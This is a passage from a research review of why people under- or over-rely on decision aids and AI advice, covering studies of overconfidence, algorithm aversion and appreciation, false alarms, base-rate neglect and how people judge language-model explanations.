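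Ordinary overconfidence accounts for much of this mistake. Let M be the person's accuracy and A the equation's. If their errors are independent, the share of disagreements in which the person is right is:

M(1 − A) / (M(1 − A) + A(1 − M))

Someone who knew that they were right 61% of the time and the equation 77% would expect to be right in about 32% of disagreements. The true figure was even lower, probably because both used the same five facts and so their errors were not independent. But participants' stated confidence averaged 77%. Someone who believes that they are as accurate as the equation should expect to be right in half the disagreements, and so has no reason to prefer its answers to their own. Participants' overconfidence was therefore just large enough to hide the equation's advantage from them, even if they fully believed what they heard about it, which is the best case for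 the view.

Another error must explain the remaining gap, from 50% to 61%. To expect 61%, participants would have had to believe either that their own accuracy was 84% or that the equation's was only 68%. The participants who had received feedback estimated 49%, almost exactly what their stated confidence implies, although they too were right only about a quarter of the time.

But the estimate cannot distinguish overconfidence from a low opinion of the aid. The percentages had to add up to 100, so anyone who answered 61% for themselves also gave the equation 39%, when it was right in about 76% of the disagreements. The estimate was also partly a guess, because participants had not viewed the equation for most jurors and so could not have known about every disagreement.

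### Whether lower confidence caused greater use

The third experiment provides the main evidence for a causal link. Its 75 participants first judged 60 jurors without the equation. Half of them then saw their average confidence and accuracy on a graph. They had to recall both figures, work out whether they were overconfident, and enter how far they should adjust their confidence. The equation became available only after this. In the final block, participants who had seen the graph viewed the equation for 68% of jurors, compared with 48% in the other group. Their answers also matched it more often (87% against 78%), and their accuracy was four points higher.

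Mean confidence in that block, however, was 74% in both groups. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from ten points to six because participants followed the equation more often, which raised their accuracy. The smaller gap therefore resulted from greater use of the equation and cannot have caused it.

Sieck and Arkes had foreseen this problem. The equation displayed its own probability of being right, which averaged about 75%, so a participant whose confidence had fallen might have raised it again after looking at the equation. To see whether the treatment lowered confidence before this could happen, the researchers ran a separate check in which nobody had access to the equation. Mean confidence was 71.1% with the treatment and 74.6% without it. This difference is weak evidence because it was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.039), which counts only differences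 in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05.

A 3.5-point drop in confidence could have led people to view the equation for 20 percentage points more of the jurors if many people thought they were about as accurate as the equation. Otherwise the drop may seem too small to explain the increase, since the treated participants in the check were still overconfident by about 13 points.

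Participants may also have acted on the accuracy figure itself. Someone who has just entered "58% correct" on a screen and then learns that an equation is right 77% of the time can see that the equation is better without feeling any less sure about a particular juror. This explanation still fits the broader claim that people neglect aids because they overrate their own accuracy. The treatment may also have hinted at what the experimenters wanted, because it told many participants that they were overconfident just before offering them a better method. This second explanation fits the broader claim less well.

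The treatment did not clearly change how often participants thought they had been right in disagreements. Afterwards, treated participants estimated 54%, compared with 61% in the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The true figures were about 20% and 25%. A better experiment would measure confidence after the treatment but before the equation appears, in the same people who then choose whether to use it.

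Attitudes to statistics also predicted use. In the first experiment, participants with a better opinion of statistics viewed the equation more often (a correlation of 0.54) and agreed with it more (0.52). Attitudes had no clear link with agreement among participants who had no access to the equation, so people who liked statistics did not simply happen to judge jurors as it did. The links were weaker in the second experiment, and participants who received the monitoring prompts viewed the equation equally often whatever their attitude. None of the correlations was significant in the third experiment, and Sieck and Arkes say they do not know why. A dislike of statistics could lead people to think that an equation is inaccurate, or to avoid it even if they think it accurate, and the overconfidence view does not account for either possibility.

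### Self-assessment and advice from AI

Studies of AI advice have found similar links between self-assessment and reliance. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people multiple-choice questions in logical reasoning. Participants answered each question, saw an AI system's answer and could then change their own. The system was right on four questions out of every six. After the first six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right with the AI's help. The researchers divided them by whether the estimate was too low, accurate or too high:

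| Estimate of own score | Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 50% | 0.65 | 0.67 | 72% |
| Accurate | 53% | 0.58 | 0.41 | 61% |
| Too high | 32% | 0.27 | 0.27 | 45% |

People who overestimated their score switched much less often and would have done better by always following the AI. He and colleagues conclude that overestimating one's competence leads to under-reliance. But participants estimated their score after they had received advice, which could produce the same pattern even if overestimation had no effect on reliance. Suppose two people both estimate that they got four questions right. One accepted a piece of good advice and did get four right, so the researchers class the estimate as accurate. The other got three right and counts as overestimating, but only because they rejected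 the advice. Asking participants to rate their first answers before they saw any advice would have avoided this problem. With only six questions, luck can also move a person from one group to another.

He and colleagues also gave some participants a tutorial, in which they tried four more questions and saw the correct answers, with explanations of any mistakes. Among people whose first estimates of their own scores were wrong, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Their overall reliance on the AI did not change significantly. Those who had overestimated themselves made somewhat better use of advice afterwards, but the improvement was too small to pass the study's strict test of significance. Accuracy among those who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%. Both changes are probably partly due to chance, because people picked out for unusually high or low scores on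 six questions will tend to score closer to the average next time, even without a tutorial.

Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019), in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, asked 529 people how familiar they were with a type of game before they played it. In the game, three diners repeatedly choose between a cheap and an expensive dish and split the bill. Two of the diners were simulated, and an "intelligent assistant" recommended which dish to order. People who said they were more familiar with this type of game later reported more trust in the assistant but followed its advice less. A high opinion of oneself explains that combination more easily than a low opinion of the assistant does. But familiarity is only a rough measure of confidence, and some of those who claimed it may have been good players.

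In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment event. Before each one, participants rated their confidence in planning it themselves and in an AI system's information. They could then request advice from the AI, and did so for 81% of the events.

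A rise of one standard deviation in self-confidence cut the odds of requesting advice to roughly a fifth, while the same rise in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds by about five. Opposite effects of similar size are expected if people subtract one kind of confidence from the other, as the perceived utility equation assumes. More self-confident participants also copied less of the advice when they did request it. These results do not show that confident participants were wrong to decline advice. People who declined it wrote less complete plans, but they were twice as likely to mention an important step that the researchers had secretly removed from the AI's advice (30% against 15%).

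### When confidence is a good reason to resist advice

The same person also tends to rely less on an aid when they are more confident in their own answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 students to find the missing panel in visual patterns. The students answered, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw the answer of an AI system that they had been told was right about 76% of the time. When the system disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81.8% of the time if their confidence was 1 and 35.9% of the time if it was 5. Each extra point of confidence reduced the odds of adoption by about 42%.

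These figures come from 206 disagreements, and the researchers chose the analysis after collecting the data. Even if the pattern is real, it may not be a fault, because people with strong evidence of their own have good reason to override even a better aid, as in the soldier example. Someone who adopts the AI's answer only when it is more likely to be right than their own will also adopt less advice as their confidence rises.

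Whether the resistance is justified depends on how accurate people are when they feel sure. Suppose two people answer questions with two possible answers, and each can consult an AI that is right 76% of the time. The first person is right 90% of the time when sure. By the formula above, they will be right in about 74% of the disagreements in which they feel sure, so they should usually keep their own answer. The second is right only 55% of the time when equally sure, and so will be right in about 28% of such disagreements and should adopt the AI's answer. Both might resist the AI's advice equally often, and a graph of confidence against adoption would look the same for each.

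Cohen and colleagues similarly point out that resisting advice helps when the AI is wrong and hurts when it is right. The students probably resisted too much overall. They got only 37% of the puzzles right on their own, although their average confidence was 3.66 out of 5, and the AI's answers raised their accuracy to only 50%. But these averages do not measure how often the students were right when they were most confident.

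One participant in the juror experiments described this policy: "If I had absolutely no clue, I went with what the equation gave me." The policy works only if people can tell when they have no clue. Sieck and Arkes found that participants' mean confidence was just three to seven points higher when they were right than when they were wrong. Their confidence was a poor guide to when to trust their own judgement, so they had little reason to use the equation only when they felt unsure.

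Confidence can also encourage people to check an aid's work. Koch's (2026) review of research on AI and self-assessment, *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, describes a survey of 319 people who used generative AI in their jobs. Those more confident in their own abilities put more effort into evaluating its output. The review also describes an experiment by Ma and co-workers in which people with better-calibrated self-confidence relied on AI more rationally. Simply making people less confident might therefore reduce their neglect of good advice but also make them worse at catching bad advice.

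### How using AI affects self-assessment

Using AI may also change what people believe about their own performance. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people answer 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message about each question. On average, they got about 13 right, roughly three more than people who answered the same questions without AI in an earlier study. But they overestimated their scores by about four.

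A second study with 452 people included a group without AI and paid participants extra for judging their own performance accurately. The results followed the same pattern. People who knew more about the technical side of AI were more confident but judged their own scores less accurately.

People who answer the same questions without AI usually show the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which low scorers overestimate themselves most and high scorers underestimate themselves. Fernandes and colleagues found that this pattern disappeared when people used AI. Koch argues that AI breaks the usual link between the quality of people's work and how well they understand it, so they judge their ability by a polished answer they could not have written alone.

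People can overestimate a score they achieved with AI without overrating their own judgement. Someone who copied nearly every answer from ChatGPT and believed it was right on 17 questions out of 20 would overestimate their score by four points without having any opinion of their own ability. That person has overrated the aid, which should lead to over-reliance rather than neglect. People also overestimate themselves without AI, so AI may not have caused the whole error.

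An AI system's stated confidence may affect people's confidence in their own judgement more directly. Koch describes an experiment by Li and co-workers in which participants' self-confidence moved towards the confidence expressed by an AI system, and the effect lasted after the system was gone. The equation in the juror task, which displayed a probability each time participants viewed it, may have had a similar effect.

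Colombatto and colleagues tested whether advice changes self-confidence. In their first study, participants could choose whether to request advice, so those who did may have differed from the start. In the second, they randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice on two of four events or on none. On average, self-confidence after planning an event did not differ between the two groups. The researchers still conclude that advice boosts self-confidence, because ratings before and after the task were less closely related among people who received it. But that result could also mean that advice raised confidence in people who began with little and lowered it in those who began with a lot. Advice had no effect on self-confidence for the last event, which everyone planned alone.

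The evidence that advice makes people worse at judging how well they are doing is mixed too. In the first study, more self-confident participants wrote less complete plans if they had requested advice, but not if they had declined it. In the second, more self-confident participants wrote more complete plans, and receiving advice did not detectably change this.

People may also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report three studies of simple tasks, such as adding two numbers, finding a spelling mistake and writing a thank-you message. The studies had 2,691 participants in total. In the first study, people said they would prefer to use AI for 33% of the tasks, but a separate group who could choose freely used it for 47%. For the easier tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. Because the two groups were different people, the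 gap does not show that any individual misjudged their own habits.

Using AI also led people to use it more later. In the third study, people first had to complete two tasks with or without AI, and then chose whether to use it for two easy ones. Those who started with AI used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who started without it. They were also less inclined to agree that the easy tasks were faster without AI. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that inertia may explain the difference in use. They counted anyone who typed at least one prompt as having used AI, including people who were just curious or checking their own answer.

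The second study compared predictions from 600 people with actual times from 1,001 people, 307 of whom were in both samples. People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5 seconds. On the easier tasks, AI made people ten seconds slower. Participants spent most of the time writing prompts and dealing with the replies, so a more capable model would not necessarily have saved them much time. The researchers excluded wrong and poor-quality answers from this comparison, so it does not measure any gain in accuracy.

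People predicted their own unaided times quite well, estimating 99 seconds on average when the true figure was 93.7. But they expected a task to take 43.3 seconds with AI, when it took 86.2. They judged the mental effort of working with AI correctly but expected working alone to be harder than it was. Both mistakes would make people use the aid too much, and neither involves overconfidence in their own abilities.

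## The view that people misjudge how often the aid is wrong

People may rely badly on an aid because they misjudge the aid, even if they judge themselves correctly. In the equation for perceived utility, this error is the term *a*, the amount by which a person overrates the aid. The same person could over-rely at one time and under-rely at another if experience changes their opinion of the aid.

People can misjudge an aid's accuracy in several ways. They may expect too much of a machine before they see it work, like the students who expected about 14 errors from the contrast detector and 46 from a human helper. After seeing it fail, they may think too badly of it. They may neglect the base rate and so misjudge how often its alarms are right. If the aid explains its answers, they may judge it by features of the explanation that have little to do with whether the answer is correct.

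### Watching a forecasting model make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. In the first study, 361 people played business school admissions officers. Their task was to predict how real past applicants had ranked among their classmates, as a percentile, from details such as test scores and interview quality. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, another made 15 forecasts and saw how they had done, a third saw both sets of results, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten new applicants, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

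In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both sets of results, and the researchers varied the payment rule. Studies 3a and 3b, with 410 and 1,036 people, used a different task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Study 4 returned to the applicants, but its 354 participants chose between the model and an earlier participant instead of between the model and themselves.

The model did better than people in every study. Human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's for the applicants and 90% to 97% more for the airline passengers. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Of the people who saw both sets of results, 83% had watched the model beat the human, and they too chose it less often than people who had not seen it perform. Seeing the human's results did not significantly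 reduce the share who chose the human.

Confidence followed a similar pattern. In Study 1, confidence in the model, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. In Study 3b the figures were 3.75 and 3.34. Confidence in the human fell significantly in only one of the four studies after people saw the human's results.

### Whether people overreact to errors

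A fall in confidence is not necessarily an overreaction. Suppose a user expects an aid to be right 93% of the time and gives this expectation as much weight as 20 observed cases. The aid then gets 12 of 15 cases right. The user's new estimate should be:

(20 × 0.93 + 12) / (20 + 15) = 0.87

The estimate rightly falls by six points. An estimate below 80% would be an overreaction, because it would be lower than both the original expectation and the observed record, so no weighting of the two could justify it.

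Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants to estimate how accurate they and the model were, so one can compare these beliefs with the truth:

| What participants estimated | True value | Estimate by the control group | Estimate after seeing both sets of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: model's forecasts within 5 percentiles | 18% | 47% | 37% |
| Study 1: own forecasts within 5 percentiles | 14% | 37% | 32% |
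| Study 3b: states the model would rank exactly right, out of 50 | 6.0 | 30.4 | 15.8 |
| Study 3b: states they would rank exactly right, out of 50 | 2.2 | 16.7 | 8.6 |
| Study 3b: model's average error, in ranks | 4.3 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| Study 3b: own average error, in ranks | 8.3 | 8.1 | 8.3 |

The true values for Study 1 follow from the average bonuses the two sets of forecasts would have earned, $1.78 and $1.38 out of a possible $10.

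People at first greatly overestimated how often the model would be right or nearly right. With experience, their estimates became more accurate but were still too high. They made worse choices even though their beliefs about the model were more accurate in this respect.

The participants in Study 1 who saw only the model's results illustrate how this can happen. They thought that 28% of the model's forecasts and 33% of their own were within five percentiles, which overrated the model by about 10 points and themselves by about 19. This nine-point difference was larger than the model's real advantage of four points, so by the perceived utility equation they should have chosen themselves, as most people who had seen the model did. Since they overrated the model too, the mistake is better explained by their high opinion of themselves, which they had no chance to correct, than by a low opinion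 of the model.

The estimates of average error in Study 3b are better evidence of overreaction. People who saw both sets of results estimated that the model was off by 6.5 ranks on average. Its actual average error in the forecasts they had watched was 4.4 ranks, and the control group estimated 5.1. Study 3a used the same task but did not show this pattern. The control group estimated 7.5 ranks, and people who saw both sets of results estimated 6.1.

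False beliefs about accuracy cannot explain all the choices. In Study 1, people who had seen both sets of results thought on average that the model had a five-point advantage, which is close to the truth, but they still tended to choose themselves. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. In Study 3b, among people who expected the model to produce more perfect forecasts than they would, 55% of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not. The researchers suggest that their confidence scale may not fully capture people's disdain for a model they have seen err.

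People may expect a human's error rate to fall and a model's to stay the same. Participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and at improving with practice. Such an expectation could justify forgiving a human error more readily, but not in these studies, because nobody got feedback during the paid forecasts, so nobody could learn from them.

The answers are also limited as evidence because participants stated their beliefs and confidence after making their choice, and some may have adjusted their answers to justify it.

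Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey similarly found that when an aid helped people to identify and manage faults in a system, its failures affected their trust more than its correct recommendations did. This too can be reasonable, because someone who expects an aid to be nearly perfect should learn more from a failure than from a success. Suppose a user thinks an aid is equally likely to be 99% or 80% accurate. One correct answer raises the odds that it is 99% accurate by a factor of only 1.24 (0.99/0.80), while one wrong answer raises the odds that it is 80% accurate by a factor of 20 (0.20/0.01).

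### Errors that a person would not have made

People may also infer an aid's error rate from the kind of mistakes it makes. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested this in two experiments, published in 2006, in which people searched for targets with an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it made either misses or false alarms, on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult trials. Participants whose aid made errors on easy trials trusted it less, and disagreed with it more on difficult trials, than those whose aid failed only on difficult trials.

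When a person fails at an easy task, it is often sensible to infer that they will fail at harder ones. A student who cannot add probably cannot do calculus. But different tasks may be hard for a machine, and an error that its user can easily spot does little damage, because the user can overrule it.

An extreme version of the soldier example shows how much the location of the errors matters. As before, a person sees clearly on one slide in five and is right on 95% of those, but on only 60% of the others. Two aids are each right on 80% of slides. The first fails only on slides where the person's view is poor, and the second fails on every slide where the view is clear. With the first aid, the person can be right on at most 80% of slides. With the second, they can rely on their own judgment for the clear slides and on the aid for the rest, and be right on 99%. But the second aid would look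 incompetent because all its errors would be obvious, and a person who stopped using it would be right on only 67%.

### When people prefer an algorithm's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often give more weight to advice when they believe that it comes from an algorithm. In most of their experiments, participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. The researchers measured the weight on advice:

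weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a person in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, receives advice of 163 and changes the guess to 150, they have given the advice a weight of 0.35. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it.

Within each of the experiments below, every participant received the same advice for a given question, and only the description of its source differed:

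| Task | Weight on advice from people | Weight on advice from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Forecasting the chart positions of songs | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 0.26 | 0.38 |

The researchers asked 119 academics, recruited mainly through a mailing list on judgement and decision making, to predict the result of the attraction experiment. The academics expected the opposite of the actual result.

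Differences in what participants had seen may explain why these findings seem to conflict with those of Dietvorst and colleagues. Participants in the experiments by Logg and colleagues had no information about the algorithm's accuracy. In the earlier studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had not seen the model perform also preferred it or were about evenly split. Both sets of results are therefore consistent with people thinking highly of algorithms at first and less highly after seeing them make errors. Seeing errors may not always have this effect, however. Logg and colleagues mention a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people still preferred an expert system's arguments after seeing it err.

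Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. In one experiment, 403 people did the airline task from Study 3a without seeing any earlier results. Of those choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves. Confidence in the algorithm was almost the same in both groups, but people were more confident in themselves than in a stranger, so the difference cannot come from a false belief about the aid. Nor can this difference explain the fall that Dietvorst and colleagues found, because that fall also appeared in Study 4, where the human was a stranger.

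A less likely explanation is that people like an algorithm only when they can take a little of its advice, as they can when adjusting an estimate but not when choosing one source for every forecast. Even when Logg and colleagues had people choose between receiving advice from an algorithm and from another person, 75% chose the algorithm.

The researchers compared 301 members of the public with 70 professionals in US national security on four tasks, including forecasts about cyber attacks and Brexit. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, so their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. Since they discounted human advice too, their behavior seems to reflect confidence in themselves more than a low opinion of algorithms.

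People can show "algorithm appreciation", in the sense of giving an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's, and still rely on the algorithm far too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, some saw the estimate of one randomly chosen person, which should have received a weight of about 0.5. Others saw an algorithm's estimate based on the guesses of 314 people, which should have received a weight of nearly 1. Participants gave the person's estimate a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34, so the shortfall was much larger for the algorithm.

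### False alarms and misses

An aid that raises alarms can give false alarms or miss real problems, and people may react differently to each kind of error. Researchers in this area use "compliance" for acting on an alarm and "reliance", in a narrower sense than elsewhere, for trusting the aid when it is silent. If users keep the two error rates apart, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

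Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. The students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was hard to read, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range. This happened on half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right on 60% of trials but erred in opposite directions:

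| | Alarms that were right | Silences that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Aid prone to false alarms | 40 of 72 (56%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| Aid prone to misses | 8 of 8 (100%) | 40 of 72 (56%) |

The researchers had told the students which kind of error to expect. Students with the miss-prone aid behaved much as they should have, responding to its alarms in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as students with the perfect aid. Those with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm. They were also worse at detecting failures, with a sensitivity of 2.04, compared with 2.61 for students with the miss-prone aid and 3.03 for those with no aid.

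The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But even before any alarm, they tracked worse than students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they were watching the gauge anyway. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more harm than misses because they damage both kinds of trust. One of their explanations is that false alarms are more noticeable, so people come to see the aid as error-prone in general.

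This explanation assumes that the students held a false belief, but nobody asked them what they believed. The researchers also offered an explanation that does not require a false belief. The aid sounded on 90% of trials, and nearly half of its alarms were false, so its users knew they would almost certainly have to check the gauge soon. Looking at it in advance may have been a sensible way to prepare. The miss-prone aid sounded on only 10% of trials, so the two groups differed in the number of interruptions as well as the type of error. Each group also had only seven or eight students, and the difference in tracking between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant.

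A later experiment did not find, in either response times or accuracy, that false alarms were more harmful in general than misses. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, had people search simulated baggage, either alone or with an aid prone to misses or to false alarms. A points system encouraged participants to be cautious, neutral or eager to report a target. Whichever of these it encouraged, people reported targets faster with the miss-prone aid.

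The aid in this experiment was right 95% of the time, according to *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018), a Flinders University thesis that includes the study. With so few errors of either kind, participants had much less reason to lose faith in the aid than the students whose aid was wrong on two trials in five. The greater harm from false alarms may therefore be limited to poor aids. Bartlett concludes more cautiously that the effect "might be less robust than earlier evidence suggested".

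False alarms can lead people to ignore true ones. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, a study of airport security screeners, tested aids that detect explosives in cabin baggage. One aid had a false-alarm rate of 20%, and only 30% of its alarms were right. Screeners using it ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets. A screener who thinks most of this aid's alarms are false is correct, so the "cry-wolf" effect need not involve a mistaken belief. The screener may still be wrong to ignore the alarms, since missing a bomb is far worse than opening a harmless bag.

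### Base rates and a biased diagnostic aid

Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* that over-reliance is often a form of base-rate neglect. A user may treat every possibility as equally likely before seeing the AI's suggestion, or mistake the AI's hit rate for the chance that the suggestion is right.

Someone who treats targets and non-targets as equally likely will believe that 90% of the alarms and 90% of the all-clears from the aid in the first table are right. The true figures are 32% and 99.4%, so base-rate neglect predicts that people will trust alarms too much and all-clears slightly too little.

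The airport screeners did the opposite and disregarded many true alarms, probably because they had experienced the false alarms firsthand. A person who has only read an aid's specifications must instead work out how often its alarms are right. Mikhaylova and colleagues propose an interface that does this calculation for the user, but their argument is theoretical and they report no test of it.

von Felten and colleagues studied base rates in an experiment with 46 people in the UK. Participants read the symptoms of fictitious patients and decided whether each had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions described colds as the most prevalent human disease and dengue as "very rare", with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. Participants gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's diagnosis and could then change their own. They did this for 60 patients with each of two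 systems.

The researchers had trained one system on equal numbers of the three diseases. They trained the other on data with most of the colds and influenza removed, so that about 90% of its training cases were dengue. Such a "class imbalance" leads a system to favour the most common class in its training data. On a common test set, the balanced system was right 81.9% of the time and the unbalanced one 73.2%. But the researchers showed participants 30 correct and 30 incorrect diagnoses from each system, so both were right half the time in the cases participants saw.

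Participants' relative AI reliance, the share of correct advice they adopted after a wrong first answer, averaged 0.55 with the balanced system and 0.12 with the unbalanced one. Their relative self-reliance, the share of wrong advice they resisted after a correct first answer, averaged 0.58 with the balanced system and 0.75 with the unbalanced one. Participants apparently noticed that the unbalanced system kept diagnosing dengue and began to disregard its advice, even when it was right. Since the two systems had the same overall accuracy, the pattern of errors must have affected reliance, as it did in the experiments with easy and difficult targets.

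The unbalanced system's advice still influenced participants, roughly doubling their odds of choosing dengue over a cold, relative to the effect of the balanced system's advice. As the trials went on, participants also became more likely to diagnose dengue before seeing any advice. Von Felten and colleagues call this a compound bias, in which the system's bias worsens the person's neglect of base rates.

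The evidence for base-rate neglect is harder to interpret. Before advice from the balanced system, participants chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold. The researchers take this to mean that people largely respected the base rate of dengue. But someone who believed the description would almost never have diagnosed dengue from symptoms that all three diseases share, so the neglect seems to have been severe from the start. However, the patients did not match the description. The balanced set contained the three diseases about equally often, so a participant who rarely answered "dengue" would have made many mistakes. Participants may have suspected that an experiment about three diseases would include all three.

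### Judging a language model by its explanations

A conversational AI system can answer questions on almost any subject, so its users seldom have a record of its errors on similar questions and have to judge each answer from its text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this. Their 301 participants read questions and a language model's answers and explanations, then estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some were multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and the others were short trivia questions, answered by GPT-4o.

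The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, the probability that a model assigns to its chosen answer. Users do not normally see this figure, although it is a reasonable guide to whether the answer is right. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. Their estimates also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the internal confidence did.

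In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A long explanation from a person may be a sign of knowledge, but here the experimenters had instructed the model how long to make its explanations. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that uncertain answers came with uncertain language, people's estimates improved in both respects.

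The overestimation may partly reflect the choice of questions. The researchers selected them so that the models' internal confidence varied widely, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Participants who knew from experience that chatbots did better on everyday questions would have overestimated the models' accuracy here without having a false belief about chatbots in general. This objection does not affect the result about length.

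Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied experienced players in a quiz tournament. Over 24 games, 23 players in nine teams drafted AI agents as teammates. On "bonus" questions, the humans agreed on an answer, saw two AI agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The humans' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and a randomly chosen agent was right 59.4% of the time, but the final answers were right 81.7% of the time.

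The researchers measured 57 features of the agents' explanations and tested how well each one predicted whether the answer was correct and whether the humans would select it:

| Best predictors of a correct answer | Cues that predicted what people selected |
|---|---|
| Understanding of the question (76%) | Use of quotations (70%) |
| Coherence of the reasoning (72%) | Similarity in meaning (66%) |
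| | Overlap in words (63%) |

Each percentage is how often that feature alone gave the right prediction. Only one feature, how well an explanation was grounded in evidence from the question, was among the six best predictors on both lists. People therefore seem to rely partly on surface features that are not the best guides to accuracy.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the players, because another language model rated the explanations for understanding and coherence. If that model could answer the question itself, it could have rated explanations of correct answers higher, which a player who didn't know the answer could not have done. The results are also correlations, so a team might have picked an explanation because it recognised the answer, not because of the quotations.

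When teams relied on the agents' confidence scores to revise an answer, they were right only 52.3% of the time. They cited agreement between the AI agents much more often, in 54.8% of their revisions. Agreement between an agent and a team could also mislead the team. When one of the agents repeated the team's own wrong answer, the team failed to adopt an available correct answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% overall. A second opinion is good evidence only if its errors are independent of one's own, and a person and a machine may get the same question wrong for the same reason.

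On other questions, agents could answer without consulting anyone, and teams could "mute" an agent that they did not trust. A team muted one agent immediately after it answered "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence, to a question about a work depicting Christ. Teams muted an agent later than would have been best in 73% of cases and earlier in 18%, but the early decisions came nearly ten questions too soon on average. This looks like slow learning combined with an occasional overreaction. However, Gor and colleagues compared the teams with an ideal player who knew in advance which questions each agent would get wrong, so a team could have judged an agent's error rate perfectly and still have muted it at the wrong time.

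Players did learn something about the agents' accuracy. At the in-person tournament, the order in which teams drafted agents correlated at 0.76 with the points those agents earned, although the teams had received no information about past performance. Teams also became better at choosing the right agent when the two disagreed.

Teams had to learn more than each agent's overall error rate. The agents ranged from 30% to 80% accuracy overall and had very different strengths, and teams muted them more on topics such as music and spatial reasoning. Suppose an agent is right on 90% of literature questions and 50% of music questions, and a game contains equal numbers of both. A player who believes the agent is right 70% of the time is correct about the game as a whole. But acting on that belief will lead a player who is right on 75% of questions in both subjects to wrongly reject the agent's literature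 answers, and a player who is right on 60% in both to wrongly accept its music answers.

The systems in both studies are now old. The quiz agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. The tendency to trust long explanations or quotations may outlast these systems because it is a habit of readers.

### Beliefs measured and beliefs inferred

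Few of these experiments show directly that a false belief about the aid caused poor reliance. Steyvers and colleagues measured belief best, because participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct, but their main results concern those estimates and not what people would do with the answers. Dietvorst and colleagues measured both beliefs and choices, but asked about beliefs only after people had chosen. von Felten and colleagues asked participants how likely the diagnoses were to be right, but did not report these ratings, which would have shown whether participants thought the unbalanced system was less accurate.

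The other experiments mostly infer beliefs from behaviour, but people might also respond slowly to an alarm or mute an agent out of habit or because of how serious a mistake would be.

People who think an aid is equally reliable have not always used it equally. McCarley, Wiegmann and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability*, had 45 younger and 45 older adults screen X-ray images of luggage, some with an aid that detected 90% of targets and raised a false alarm on 25% of bags without one. The two age groups did not differ in how reliable they thought the aid was, but it improved only the younger adults' sensitivity, which suggests that the older adults made too little use of it.

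## The view that people rely for reasons other than accuracy

People may correctly judge both their own error rate and an aid's and still rely on the less accurate source, because they want something besides accuracy. Someone might reject a more accurate aid because they hope for a perfect answer or want to earn the result without help. People might also save attention by following an aid they know to be fallible. If such aims are common, correct information about error rates will often leave behaviour unchanged.

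### Choosing the worse source knowingly

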